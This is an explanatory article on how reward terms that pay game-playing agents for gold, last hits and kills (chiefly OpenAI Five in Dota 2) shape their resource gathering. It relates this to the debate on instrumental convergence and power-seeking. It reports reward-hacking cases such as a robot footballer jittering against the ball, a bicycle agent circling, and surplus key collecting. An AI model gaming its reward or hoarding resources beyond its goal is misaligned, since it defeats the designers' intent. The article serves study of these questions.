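# Rewards that pay game-playing AI agents for resources, and what happens when the payments are removed

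## How a reward can pay for resources, and why it matters

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that certain intermediate aims, such as surviving or acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that most capable agents will pursue them. Its most prominent advocates are Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The hypothesis underlies a worry in AI safety that an advanced system whose goals differ from its makers' would compete with people for resources and control. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that training might make acquiring resources a goal in its own right, because many tasks require resources and training would keep reinforcing their acquisition.

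The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador take the opposite view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argue that people project their own evolutionary history onto machines. Intelligence helped individual primates to dominate others and so to reproduce, and people now confuse it with the drive to dominate. LeCun and Zador define intelligence as only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They say AI systems have undergone nothing like the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males of both species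 fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A believer in instrumental convergence can accept everything in the essay about instincts, because the hypothesis requires only a goal and enough foresight to see that resources would help. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to predict what agents will do. Tarsney sees some truth in the claim about power but doubts how much it predicts, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences, including the mathematical theorems on power-seeking, establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the worry.

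Whether a game-playing program's resource gathering is evidence in this dispute depends on what the program was rewarded for. These programs never evolved, and many of them accumulate gold, units, territory or points with great skill. Ngo and colleagues cite one result of this kind, in which language models fine-tuned to maximise the reward in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. But designers choose what a program learns to maximise, and in several famous cases they rewarded gathering directly. If an agent collects gold because every unit adds to its reward, that fits LeCun and Zador's view, since people set that goal, but collecting gold when only victory is rewarded would be evidence for the other side.

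### Rewards, policies and horizons

These programs learned largely by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines the basic terms. An agent observes the state of the game and picks an action, and the training program returns a number called the reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy, which in modern systems is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average total reward per game.

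In a two-sided game, an agent usually trains against another copy of itself, which researchers call self-play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2 in April 2019. It played against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. Self-play keeps the opponent near the agent's level, so the agent can both win and lose at every stage from random play to expert play.

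Most training also discounts the future. A reward that arrives k steps later counts for only γ^k of its face value, where the discount factor γ usually lies just below 1. Berner and colleagues convert γ into a stretch of game time, the horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the game time that each step takes. OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds, so with γ = 0.9993 the horizon is about three minutes. A reward one full horizon away keeps roughly 37% of its weight. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, so at the opening the final victory carries less than a millionth of its full weight. If victory were the only reward, training would give hardly any credit to an early investment in gold that decided the game half an hour later. A designer who wants good play in the opening therefore has to lengthen the horizon or reward something that happens sooner.

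### Why designers add payments

A win-only reward depends only on the result of the game. Papers also call it sparse, binary or, where draws have their own value, ternary. Sutton and Barto (2018) recommend it for chess in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they warn that an agent rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if that meant losing the game. They say the reward should express what the designer wants and leave the agent to find out how to achieve it.

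Designers break this rule for practical reasons. One is that success may be too rare to learn from. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Brown University, compares this to training a dog to fetch slippers. An owner who gives a treat only when the dog completes the whole task may never give one. Self-play reduces this problem, because in a game without draws one side wins every time. It helps much less with the other problem, credit assignment, which means working out which of an agent's many actions brought about the result. A chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150, but OpenAI Five took some 20,000 actions per game, and a single win or loss at the end gives little information about any one of them.

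Designers create a shaped reward by adding hand-written terms for steps that they think lead towards the real goal, such as damaging an enemy building. A term that directly rewards gaining a resource, or an event that brings one, is a resource payment. A pseudo-reward is an extra training signal that is not part of the game's result. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had one for following a human build order, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units.

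Extra reward terms can go wrong in the way Sutton and Barto fear. Parr gives the example of a robot footballer rewarded for scoring and also for getting the ball. The small rewards for contact add up to more than a goal is worth, so the robot vibrates against the ball without ever trying to score.

### Payments that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Give each state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential. For every move from a state s to a state s′, add this to the ordinary reward:

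F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping is a form of shaped reward in which the agent receives a payment when the potential rises and gives it back when the potential falls.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on the 1999 paper, uses a bicycle to show why the refund is needed. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so rolling forward and back earns 1 each time. Without discounting, the agent can keep collecting this reward forever without reaching the goal. If the extra 3 comes from a potential, a backward move earns −4 and the round trip earns −2, the same as without the bonus. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards its goal but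 didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Potentials are safe because they do not change which action is best. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from there. Adding the potential-based term lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s), which does not depend on a, so every available action loses the same amount. Klassen points out that the reduction is also Φ(s) if the agent follows any other policy from there, which matters in practice because no trained network plays perfectly.

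Suppose an agent starts a game with no gold, gains 1,000 units, loses 400 and ends with 600. Let γ = 1, and let the potential be 0.006 per unit of gold held, a figure taken from OpenAI Five. The table compares potential-based shaping with a rule that rewards every gain and never deducts anything for losses.

| Event | Gold held afterwards | Potential-based payment | Payment never taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
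| Gains 1,000 | 1,000 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Loses 400 | 600 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Game ends | none counted | −3.6 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | +6.0 |

Under the potential-based rule, the agent gets rewards for resources early enough to guide learning, and these rewards cancel out over the whole game. Under the other rule, the agent keeps its reward of 6 whatever happens to the gold. It could lose all 1,000 units, collect another 1,000 and end up with a reward of 12.

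Designers can easily forget the refund at the end, which requires setting the final state's potential to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping terms over a game of N steps and shows that the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). The final potential must be zero because it can otherwise vary with how the agent plays, while the starting potential is fixed. In the gold example, a nonzero final potential would give the agent a reward of 3.6 for ending the game with 600 unspent units, which encourages hoarding. Grześ gives a starker example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, the agent does better by choosing the ending with no reward. Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee. Grześ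 also extends the analysis to games with several agents, where shaping could create a new equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone).

When the discount factor γ is below 1, an agent that holds its gold loses (1 − γ)Φ in reward at every step. At γ = 0.9993, an agent holding 1,000 units loses 0.0042 per step. The agent therefore eventually gives back any potential-based reward it receives for gold, and gains nothing from it in the end.

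OpenAI Five's gold term worked like the last column of the table, and Berner and colleagues state that the guarantees do not apply to their reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has also used simpler direct rewards without the guarantee, although Parr tells students that everybody changed how they did shaping after the 1999 paper.

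Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added term may lead to a worse policy. This means that some environment exists in which the term changes the best policy, but Dota 2 need not be that environment. If gold is nearly always worth collecting for the sake of winning, rewarding the agent for collecting it could leave play almost unchanged. The theorem gives reason to suspect that such a reward changes play, but only an experiment can measure how much.

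### Four sources of gathering

Rewarding a game-playing agent for resources is one of four things that can make it gather them. Another is imitation. Designers often start training from records of human games, or reward an agent for playing like the people in them. Human players gather resources, so an agent that imitates them well will too. Its gathering then reflects what people found useful, whether or not the agent could have discovered this on its own.

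Scripted code is easier to overlook. In OpenAI Five, the developers wrote a fixed schedule, with some random variation, that set which items each hero bought. The network learned to obtain gold but never had to learn what gold was for, because the script spent the gold on items. Describing the program as an agent that amassed wealth and invested it would credit the network with decisions that programmers made.

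Without the payment, a resource has only instrumental value, which comes from helping to reach something else. In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, a robot earns 1 for each empty can it collects and loses 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Recharging earns nothing, but when the battery is low enough and the risk of running flat is high enough, the best policy is to recharge, because a charged robot can go on finding cans. The textbook leaves out the option to recharge when the battery is full, since it would be pointless.

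The same reasoning gives the value of gold. Suppose a win pays 100, a loss pays 0, and there is no discounting. For a win-only agent, gold is worth 100 times the amount by which it raises the chance of winning. If 1,000 units raise that chance by two percentage points, they are worth 2. If the game is already decided, they are worth nothing. A paid agent that receives 0.006 per unit gets an extra 6 for the same 1,000 units in every situation, as much as it would gain from a six-point rise in its chance of winning. It therefore does best to fetch useless gold even when the detour lowers its chance of winning by five points. This is surplus gathering, collecting a resource after it has stopped helping towards the goal, and it is the clearest sign of a payment in an agent's behaviour.

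The effect of the payment may be hard to see in ordinary play. Resources help a great deal early in most strategy games, so an agent paid for resources and an agent rewarded only for winning would both collect them, and their recorded play would look much the same. The arithmetic also applies to ideal agents. A trained network only approximates one, using habits that raised its reward in training, and it may keep gathering resources after an ideal agent would stop.

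### Three ways to remove the payment

The most direct test, called an ablation, is to train a new agent from scratch with the payment deleted and everything else unchanged. If the new agent gathers as much as the old one, the payment explains little of the gathering. A drop is harder to interpret because the payment was there to speed up learning, so an agent trained without it may be weaker at everything, including gathering. Comparing agents of equal playing strength is therefore more informative than comparing agents with equal training time. Experimenters may also have to lengthen the horizon to make a win-only reward work at all, in which case the agents differ in more than the payment.

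Alternatively, the experimenter can start by paying an agent for resources, then stop partway through training. The agent already knows how to gather, so lack of skill can't explain low gathering afterward. Only winning is now rewarded, so further training should reduce any gathering that makes the agent win less often. The size of the drop is an estimate of the surplus. But training puts very little pressure on a habit that barely lowers the win rate, so the habit may persist for a long time even if it has no instrumental value. This design also can't show that the agent would have learned to gather without the payment.

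Removing the reward for a resource after training would have no effect, because the finished network acts without using the reward. An experimenter can instead put the trained agent, with its network frozen, into a version of the game where the resource no longer helps, and count how much it still collects. An agent that collects the resource only when it is useful should stop. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key, and was trained with more boxes than keys. When the experimenters supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had never been rewarded for collecting keys, so surplus collecting in a test like this does not by itself prove that a reward for the resource was the cause.

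## OpenAI Five: what the reward paid for gold, last hits and kills

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a powerful unit with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Three lanes join the bases, and towers along them shoot at attackers. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes throughout the game. A hero earns gold by killing an enemy hero or by striking the killing blow on an enemy creep, which is called a last hit. Players call the routine killing of creeps for gold "farming". They spend gold on items that make their heroes stronger. Heroes also gain experience, which raises their level and improves their abilities.

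OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network, one for each hero. On 13 April 2019 it beat the Dota 2 world champions, a team called OG, in two games of 38 and 21 minutes. Later that month it played 7,257 games against the public over four days and won 99.4% of them. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let one player control several units. Eight months before beating OG, it had lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training, which brought the total to about 45,000 years of self-play.

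### The reward table

The developers wrote the reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, and afterwards made only minor changes. Berner and colleagues list some twenty terms. These matter most for gathering:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero who gains it |
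| Making a last hit | −0.16 | The hero who makes it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |

The agent gained reward overall from last hits and kills, even though both have negative values in the reward. A last hit brings gold and experience, which the agent was already rewarded for. The developers thought the total was too high, so they deducted 0.16 for each last hit, which left it worth about 0.4 overall. The gold and experience must therefore have been worth about 0.56. They deducted 0.6 for killing a hero for the same reason, since a kill brings a great deal of gold and experience.

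Kollortz (2019), in a set of student slides from Heidelberg University titled *Open AI Five*, gives somewhat different weights of +0.16 for a last hit and 2.5 for a win, but the same 0.006 for gold. The slides cite an earlier note by an OpenAI developer, so they may describe an earlier version of the reward. If so, the reward for winning later doubled relative to the reward for gold.

### Rivals, time and teammates

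The training program adjusted these numbers before the agent learned from them. First, it subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. OpenAI (2018), in a post on an earlier version of the agent, explains that this stopped the two sides from finding situations that benefited both. Two teams could otherwise farm peacefully on their own halves of the map and both collect large rewards. If every hero on both teams gains 1,000 gold, for example, the subtraction reduces each hero's net reward from gold to zero.

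Even with the subtraction, heroes still had an incentive to gather gold, because each additional 100 gold a hero picked up added 0.6 to its own side's rewards, whatever the enemy did. In effect, the agent earned its reward for a lead in gold, so it could also gain by keeping gold from the enemy. Each 100 gold that an enemy hero failed to collect was worth 0.12 to every hero on the agent's team.

Time also mattered. Heroes grow so much stronger during a game that late on they can kill many creeps with one stroke, and the late game would otherwise have dominated the rewards. The program therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

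0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. A unit of gold pays 0.006 at the start, 36% of that after 20 minutes, and about 10% after 45. Since the reward for winning never shrinks, a detour for gold late in a long game is a much worse bargain than the same detour early on.

The last adjustment, which the developers called team spirit, set how far the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

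r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit, a number from 0 to 1. Take a hero that collects 100 units of gold, worth 0.6. At τ = 0 it keeps the whole 0.6. At τ = 0.3 it receives 0.456 and each teammate 0.036, and at τ = 1 all five heroes receive 0.12. The total stays the same, but the share that goes to the collector falls by four-fifths.

The developers wanted the heroes to play for the team, so they aimed to end with a team spirit (τ) of 1. They started lower because a hero learns the basics faster when its reward depends mostly on its own actions. In short test runs, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. For OpenAI Five, the developers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training.

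### What a win was worth in gold

At full team spirit, one unit of gold gives each hero a reward of 0.006 / 5 = 0.0012. A win gives each hero 5, so before time weighting it is worth 5 / 0.0012, or about 4,200 units of gold. The subtraction leaves each losing hero with −5, so the gap between winning and losing is 10, or about 8,300 units of gold.

These sums are modest for Dota 2. According to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), an esports site's account of the match against OG, OG's richest hero finished the first game more than 18,000 gold ahead of its poorest. Time weighting makes a win more valuable as the game goes on. After 30 minutes, a win is worth about 19,000 units of gold, and the difference between winning and losing is worth about 39,000.

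But this exchange rate applies only to a win that is about to happen, because later rewards are discounted. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 30 minutes away is ten horizons off and has a weight of about e^(−10), or 0.00005. Its reward of 5 shrinks to 0.0002, less than the reward for one unit of gold.

The developers lengthened the horizon as training went on. After the match against OG, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game and the code. After two months Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The table shows how much gold a hero would have to collect at once to earn the same reward as a win, before time weighting. Every figure doubles if a win is compared with a loss.

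| Stage | Horizon | Team spirit | Gold equal to a win now | Gold equal to a win in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Rerun | 180 seconds | 0.3 | 1,100 | 0.05 |
| End of Rerun | 360 seconds | 0.8 | 2,300 | 16 |
| End of OpenAI Five | 840 seconds | 1.0 | 4,200 | 490 |

Rerun's horizon never exceeded six minutes, so at the start of a half-hour game the prospect of winning counted for no more than 16 units of gold. Rerun still became stronger than the agent that beat the world champions. It must therefore have learned its opening play almost entirely from the extra terms in the reward.

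The extra terms also include large rewards for destroying towers and barracks, which a hero with better items can do sooner. Gold collected in the fifth minute might help to bring down a tower in the eighth, within a 180-second horizon. Gold could therefore help the agent earn other rewards even when the final victory was too far off to count. The reward table alone cannot show how much of the early farming came from the reward for gold and how much from the rewards for buildings.

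Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with horizons of up to 12 minutes. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the version it had started from, though the gains shrank at the longest ones. The improvement suggests that the shorter horizon had made the agent neglect some investments that help win games.

### Earning gold and keeping it

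The agent never had to give back its reward for gaining gold, and it received no further reward for holding gold unspent. It also received a small bonus, a tenth of the rate for gaining gold, when a hero bought items without using the courier that normally delivers them. The agent therefore had a reason to keep earning gold indefinitely but no direct reason to hoard it.

Its use of buybacks fits this. A player whose hero dies can pay gold to bring it back at once, and human players usually save this for emergencies. In the first game against OG, the agent bought heroes back early. Player.One (2019) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, was not surprised, because the agent generally favoured short-term gains. Brockman wrote during the match that in test games the humans would laugh at the buybacks and then lose. The network had controlled buybacks since December 2018,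 when the developers removed the script that previously did so. The buybacks may simply have been good play, but the agent also kept the reward it had already received for the gold it spent on them.

Berner and colleagues also found that the final agent used consumable items, such as those that heal a hero, more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better moment. The scripted shopping may explain this. Until a certain point in the game, the script kept each hero stocked with a fixed set of consumables and replaced any that were used, so the network didn't have to decide whether a replacement was worth the gold, as a human player does.

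OpenAI staff gave a further reason when they answered questions on Reddit in April 2019. A team member, nadipity, wrote that when the courier brought a hero an item it didn't need, the hero would often use it immediately, especially if its item slots were full. Another developer in the same session suspected that heroes placed several wards (items that reveal part of the map) on one spot to free up slots for more valuable items. Neither habit is strong evidence of how the agent valued resources, because the script had chosen the purchases.

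### How the agents played

Early in training, the agents went for large group fights instead of building up resources for later. If a fight went well, they often won in under 20 minutes, but if the enemy avoided fighting, they fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. This suggests that the reward for gold did not dominate everything else, since one would then expect the agents to farm whenever they could.

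At one stage all five heroes crowded into a single lane and fought anyone who came near. Berner and colleagues describe this as a trap in which the agents gained more reward in the short term but lost the resources of the other two lanes. To stop this, the developers assigned heroes to lanes at random and deducted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent outside its lanes. This was a heavy penalty, equal to the reward for 25 units of gold, but a later test found little benefit from it. Still, the episode shows that rewarding gold did not automatically send the agents to where the gold was, because fighting was also rewarded, and sooner.

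By June 2018 the agent was beating amateur teams, but the professional commentator William Lee, known as Blitz, watched its test matches and judged its last-hitting to be about as good as the median Dota player's. OpenAI also observed that the agent gave up gold from farming to group its heroes, attack towers and control more of the map, much as professionals do. OpenAI took this as evidence that the agent was planning over a long horizon. While training the agent, OpenAI had raised the half-life of future rewards, the delay at which a reward loses half its weight, from 46 seconds to five minutes.

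The reward table suggests a less impressive explanation. Destroying an outermost tower gives every hero 2.25, which at full team spirit equals the reward for 1,875 units of gold. If the 2018 reward was similar, the agent earned more by attacking a tower than by staying with the creeps, and this required at most a few minutes of foresight. The agent did give up small rewards for larger ones later. One of the developers in the session with nadipity said it also learned to move heroes between lanes early in the game, despite an immediate loss of reward. But these examples do not show that it was giving up gold for the sake of winning.

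As the agents improved, their gathering came to depend more on the state of the game. They pressed their advantage in large battles when they were well ahead, and avoided fights and collected resources when they were behind. This looks like instrumental reasoning, in which a weaker team builds up its strength before fighting again. A fixed reward per unit of gold doesn't by itself explain the difference, because the reward is the same whether a team is ahead or behind.

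The rest of the reward might explain the farming, however. A team that is behind tends to lose fights. In each lost fight, it loses 1 point of reward for every hero that dies, and the enemy gains rewards that the program subtracts from the team's own. Farming may then earn more than anything else the team can still do. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching the games cannot show which is right.

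A clearer sign of surplus gathering would be a team that delayed winning to keep farming. The reward did not rule this out. With the final horizon of 840 seconds, delaying a win by one minute reduces each hero's reward for winning by about 7%, or 0.34. After 20 minutes of play, a team could make that up by extending its lead in gold by about 800 units during the extra minute. The delay would also postpone and shrink the separate reward for damaging the ancient. Including that loss raises the figure to about 1,300, which a dominant team might well manage.

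There is little sign that OpenAI Five prolonged games to collect more gold. It beat the professional team Alliance in 17 minutes in one game and OG in 21 in another, less than half the usual length. A few fast wins are evidence against deliberate stalling, but they don't rule out some unnecessary farming.

### Gold for the support heroes

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the agents also gave their support heroes a lot of gold and experience early on. This let the team's damage peak sooner, so that it could win fights and finish the game quickly. Human teams usually give priority to a "carry", a hero that becomes very powerful once it has expensive items. Supports help the carry and often leave gold and kills to it.

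A similar pattern was still visible a year later. The Game Haus notes that in the first game against OG, the gap between the richest and poorest heroes was just over 7,000 gold for OpenAI Five and 18,000 for OG. OpenAI Five's supports killed enemies as quickly as possible instead of holding back for the carry, and whichever hero struck last got the gold. The site adds that success in team fights may also have enriched the supports.

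The way the program rewarded individual heroes may explain part of this, though this is inferred from the reward and OpenAI did not test it. At a team spirit of 0.3, a support that takes 100 units of gold receives a reward of 0.456, but only 0.036 if it leaves them to a teammate. Early training therefore gave supports a strong reason to take gold. At full team spirit, a support receives the same reward whoever collects the gold, so the gold reward gives it no reason either to take the gold or to leave it to the carry. Further training would change the habit only if sharing the gold differently helped the team to earn other rewards.

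The way play developed gives some support for this. Berner and colleagues say that the agents began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes as they improved, like human players. Team spirit was rising over the same training run, but the agents were also becoming more skilled and their horizon was getting longer, so the timing is weak evidence. Berner and colleagues say only that the shaped reward probably influenced the style of play, which they found hard to analyse rigorously.

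### When the reward was wrong

While debugging OpenAI Five, a team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it raised the agent's chance of winning but left its shaped reward about the same. A reward for winning alone would have favored the change.

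For a time, a bug also gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, although a higher level makes a hero stronger. OpenAI found the bug in the code that had trained the agent to beat amateur teams, so the agent had evidently played well despite the penalty. OpenAI published a comparison with a training run in which it had fixed this and several other bugs.

The bug is weak evidence that the details of the reward hardly matter, or that the payment for gold could have been quite different without changing much. It takes a lot of experience to reach level 25, so many games would have ended before the penalty applied, whereas the payment for gold applied from the first minute of every game. OpenAI did not report whether heroes close to level 25 began to avoid experience. Such avoidance would have been good evidence that the agents were following the payments even where these conflicted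 with winning.

A smaller project at the Chinese company Tencent used a similar reward for King of Glory, a mobile game much like Dota 2. In *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained an agent for one-on-one games against the game's built-in computer opponent. The agent received 0.001 for each unit by which it increased its lead in gold and 2 for winning, so a win was worth 2,000 units of gold lead, or 4,000 compared with a loss. Other terms rewarded it for health, kills and damage to towers. Xiong and colleagues say that the gold term encourages the hero to gain more gold. They also found that how well the agent learned was not very sensitive to the coefficients within a reasonable range. They did not report how much gold it collected under different coefficients, or whether it would have farmed less if the gold term had been zero.

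## Dota 2 agents rewarded only for winning

OpenAI twice trained Dota 2 agents with no reward except for the result of the game. Both agents learned to play, but they learned more slowly than agents with a shaped reward and ended up weaker. OpenAI did not publish how much gold either agent collected. The experiments therefore measure how the extra rewards affected playing strength, but the rewards' effect on farming has to be inferred.

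### One hero against one hero

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built an agent for the one-against-one version of Dota 2, in which each player controls a single hero and wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the agent received rewards for winning and for basic measures such as health and last hits. In August 2017 it beat several leading professionals, including the former world champion Dendi.

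In June 2018, OpenAI reported results for a Dota 2 agent rewarded only for winning. It learned about ten times more slowly than agents trained with shaped rewards, and its progress partly stalled in the middle of training, whereas theirs was usually smooth. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, which OpenAI equates with semi-professional play. The best agent trained with shaped rewards reached 90.

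OpenAI tested farming skill by counting a hero's last hits over ten minutes in an empty lane. A bot that followed hand-written rules got 70 out of a theoretical maximum of 101. OpenAI estimated about 97 for the shaped agent, extrapolating because the agent destroyed the tower before the ten minutes were up. OpenAI gave no figure for the win-only agent, so the test doesn't show how much of this skill depended on the reward for last hits.

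The win-only agent probably learned to take last hits, because a hero that misses them falls behind in gold and experience, and a semi-professional opponent would punish that. But there are other ways to win this game besides farming. When OpenAI let the public play the shaped agent, some people beat it by buying items that made their hero faster, killing it early and using the lead to kill it again. Others led a growing crowd of creeps around the map until the agent's tower fell. The win-only agent could also have relied on early kills, so its rating alone does not show that it farmed well.

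Readers disagreed about what the result meant for the full game. In a 2018 Reddit discussion, gwern, who writes about deep learning, took it as a sign that shaped rewards might not be particularly necessary. Another commenter suspected that the five-a-side agent could not have learned without them. In April 2019 nadipity, who answered questions on Reddit for the OpenAI team, said the team had had some success with win-only training for one hero but had not yet tried it with five.

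### Five heroes against five

In a later, small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues switched off all the partial rewards and left only the one for the result of the game. They were surprised that the agent learned to beat a scripted bot consistently. It needed far more games to reach the same strength as an agent trained with the partial rewards, which they call important for successful training elsewhere in the paper.

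| | One against one | Five against five |
|---|---|---|
| Win-only agent's TrueSkill | 70 | 155 |
| Shaped agent's TrueSkill | 90 (best agent) | Above 175 (small-scale runs) |
| Scripted bot's TrueSkill | Not given | 100 to 105 |
| Gold or last hits of the win-only agent | Not given | Not given |

The ratings in the two columns are not comparable, so the five-a-side agent's 155 does not mean it is the better player. On the five-a-side scale, random play scores 0 and a scripted bot that beats beginners but loses to amateurs scores about 105. A semi-professional scores only 70 on the one-against-one scale.

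In the five-a-side ratings, an agent with an 8.3-point lead wins about 80% of games. If that relation holds over larger gaps, the win-only agent would almost never lose to the scripted bot. Agents trained with shaped rewards at the same small scale passed a rating of 175 in about a week, and at that level would beat the win-only agent in roughly 97% of games. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254.

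Berner and colleagues also watched the win-only agent's games. It seemed to play less effectively than the shaped agent at the beginning, but it had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. If the reward for gold had been responsible for much of the farming, removing it would be expected to weaken early play, because farming takes up much of the early game. However, this is the only published description of how the agent played, and it doesn't mention gold or last hits. The agent may have ignored the creeps, tried to kill them but timed its blows badly, or farmed adequately and lost ground through poor positioning.

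Low skill could produce the same pattern, since OpenAI Five also favoured large fights early in its training, even though it was rewarded for gold. Berner and colleagues do not compare how the win-only agent and a shaped agent farmed when each had just reached 155.

Beating the scripted bot also doesn't prove that the agent farmed. Dota 2 gives every hero a small automatic income, and heroes earn more by killing enemy heroes. A team that fought well could buy useful items without farming many creeps.

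### Why farming is harder to learn from wins alone

OpenAI's training method suggests why agents rewarded only for winning might learn to fight more easily than to farm. The system processed games in pieces of about 34 seconds, few of which contained the end of a game, so the agent had to learn mostly from its own forecasts. At every step the network estimated how much reward was still to come, and training favoured actions that led to a higher estimate than expected. For a win-only agent, that estimate depends only on its chance of winning and how soon the win would come. Training therefore favours collecting gold once the network has learned that heroes with more gold tend to win.

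A big fight can greatly change the chance of winning. In the first game against the world champions, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning fell after about five minutes, when it lost several heroes in quick succession. It rose to 95% after about 18 minutes, when the agent killed three of the human team's heroes in a row and advanced down the middle lane.

A single last hit barely changes the chance of winning. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1,000 gold raises that chance by two percentage points. Last-hitting a creep worth 40 gold then raises it by 0.08 percentage points. Detecting this by comparing game results would take about 800,000 games with the extra last hit and another 800,000 without it, just to bring the random error down to the size of the effect. An agent trained with OpenAI Five's reward for gold immediately receives 0.24 for the same 40 gold, before any adjustments.

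A win-only agent benefits from the fact that a network learns habits that apply to many creeps. At the same rate, a habit that brings in 100 extra last hits per game raises the chance of winning by eight percentage points, and about 80 games with the habit and 80 without it would reduce the random error to that size. The agent can therefore learn the benefit of farming from wins and losses, but it must first farm often enough for the benefit to show. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published how much a unit of gold was worth to the win-only agent.

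### What else differed between the runs

The win-only agent in the five-a-side experiment lost about twenty reward terms at once, including those for gold, experience, health, towers and barracks, and the penalty for dying. A hero that dies often or stands in the wrong place will play the opening badly even if it pursues gold as much as before. To isolate the effect of the resource rewards, OpenAI would have had to remove only the terms for gold, experience and last hits.

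Berner and colleagues also changed the horizon, from 180 seconds for the shaped agent to one hour for the win-only agent. They had little choice, because with the shorter horizon the final victory would have counted for almost nothing at the start of a game, whereas with the longer one it has a little under half its full weight. But a longer horizon should also encourage farming, because gold helps the agent later in the game. The experiment therefore combined a change that probably increased farming with the removal of the shaped rewards, which probably reduced it.

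The horizon may also explain some of the slow learning. Berner and colleagues started from an already skilled agent when they tested longer horizons on shaped agents, because they did not expect agents trained from scratch to plan far ahead. Training a shaped agent from scratch with a one-hour horizon would have shown how much of the delay came from the horizon.

Another limitation is that OpenAI's small runs learned from batches an eighth the size of those used for Rerun, the second champion-level agent. The gap in ratings is too large to be chance, since four identical shaped runs differed by only about 2 points. But larger batches might have helped the win-only agent more, because they average out the luck in individual games, which affects its rewards more. More training might also have helped it catch up. In the strategy game Generals.io, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play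 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shaped agents' lead over win-only ones shrank as training continued.

The win-only agents also relied on scripted code to buy their items in the five-a-side game. Without the script, an agent would have had to learn both to collect gold and to spend it well, and neither skill is much use without the other. OpenAI had also restricted the one-against-one agent to a few dozen approved sets of items. A developer in the April 2019 session with nadipity said that experiments with a network that learned what to buy had been promising, but the team ran out of time to use them.

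### Creep blocking

Creep blocking is a smaller example of a behaviour that appeared without its own reward. At the start of a game, a hero can walk in front of its own creeps to slow them down. The two sides' creeps then meet closer to the hero's tower, where the hero can take last hits more safely. This better position makes gold easier to collect.

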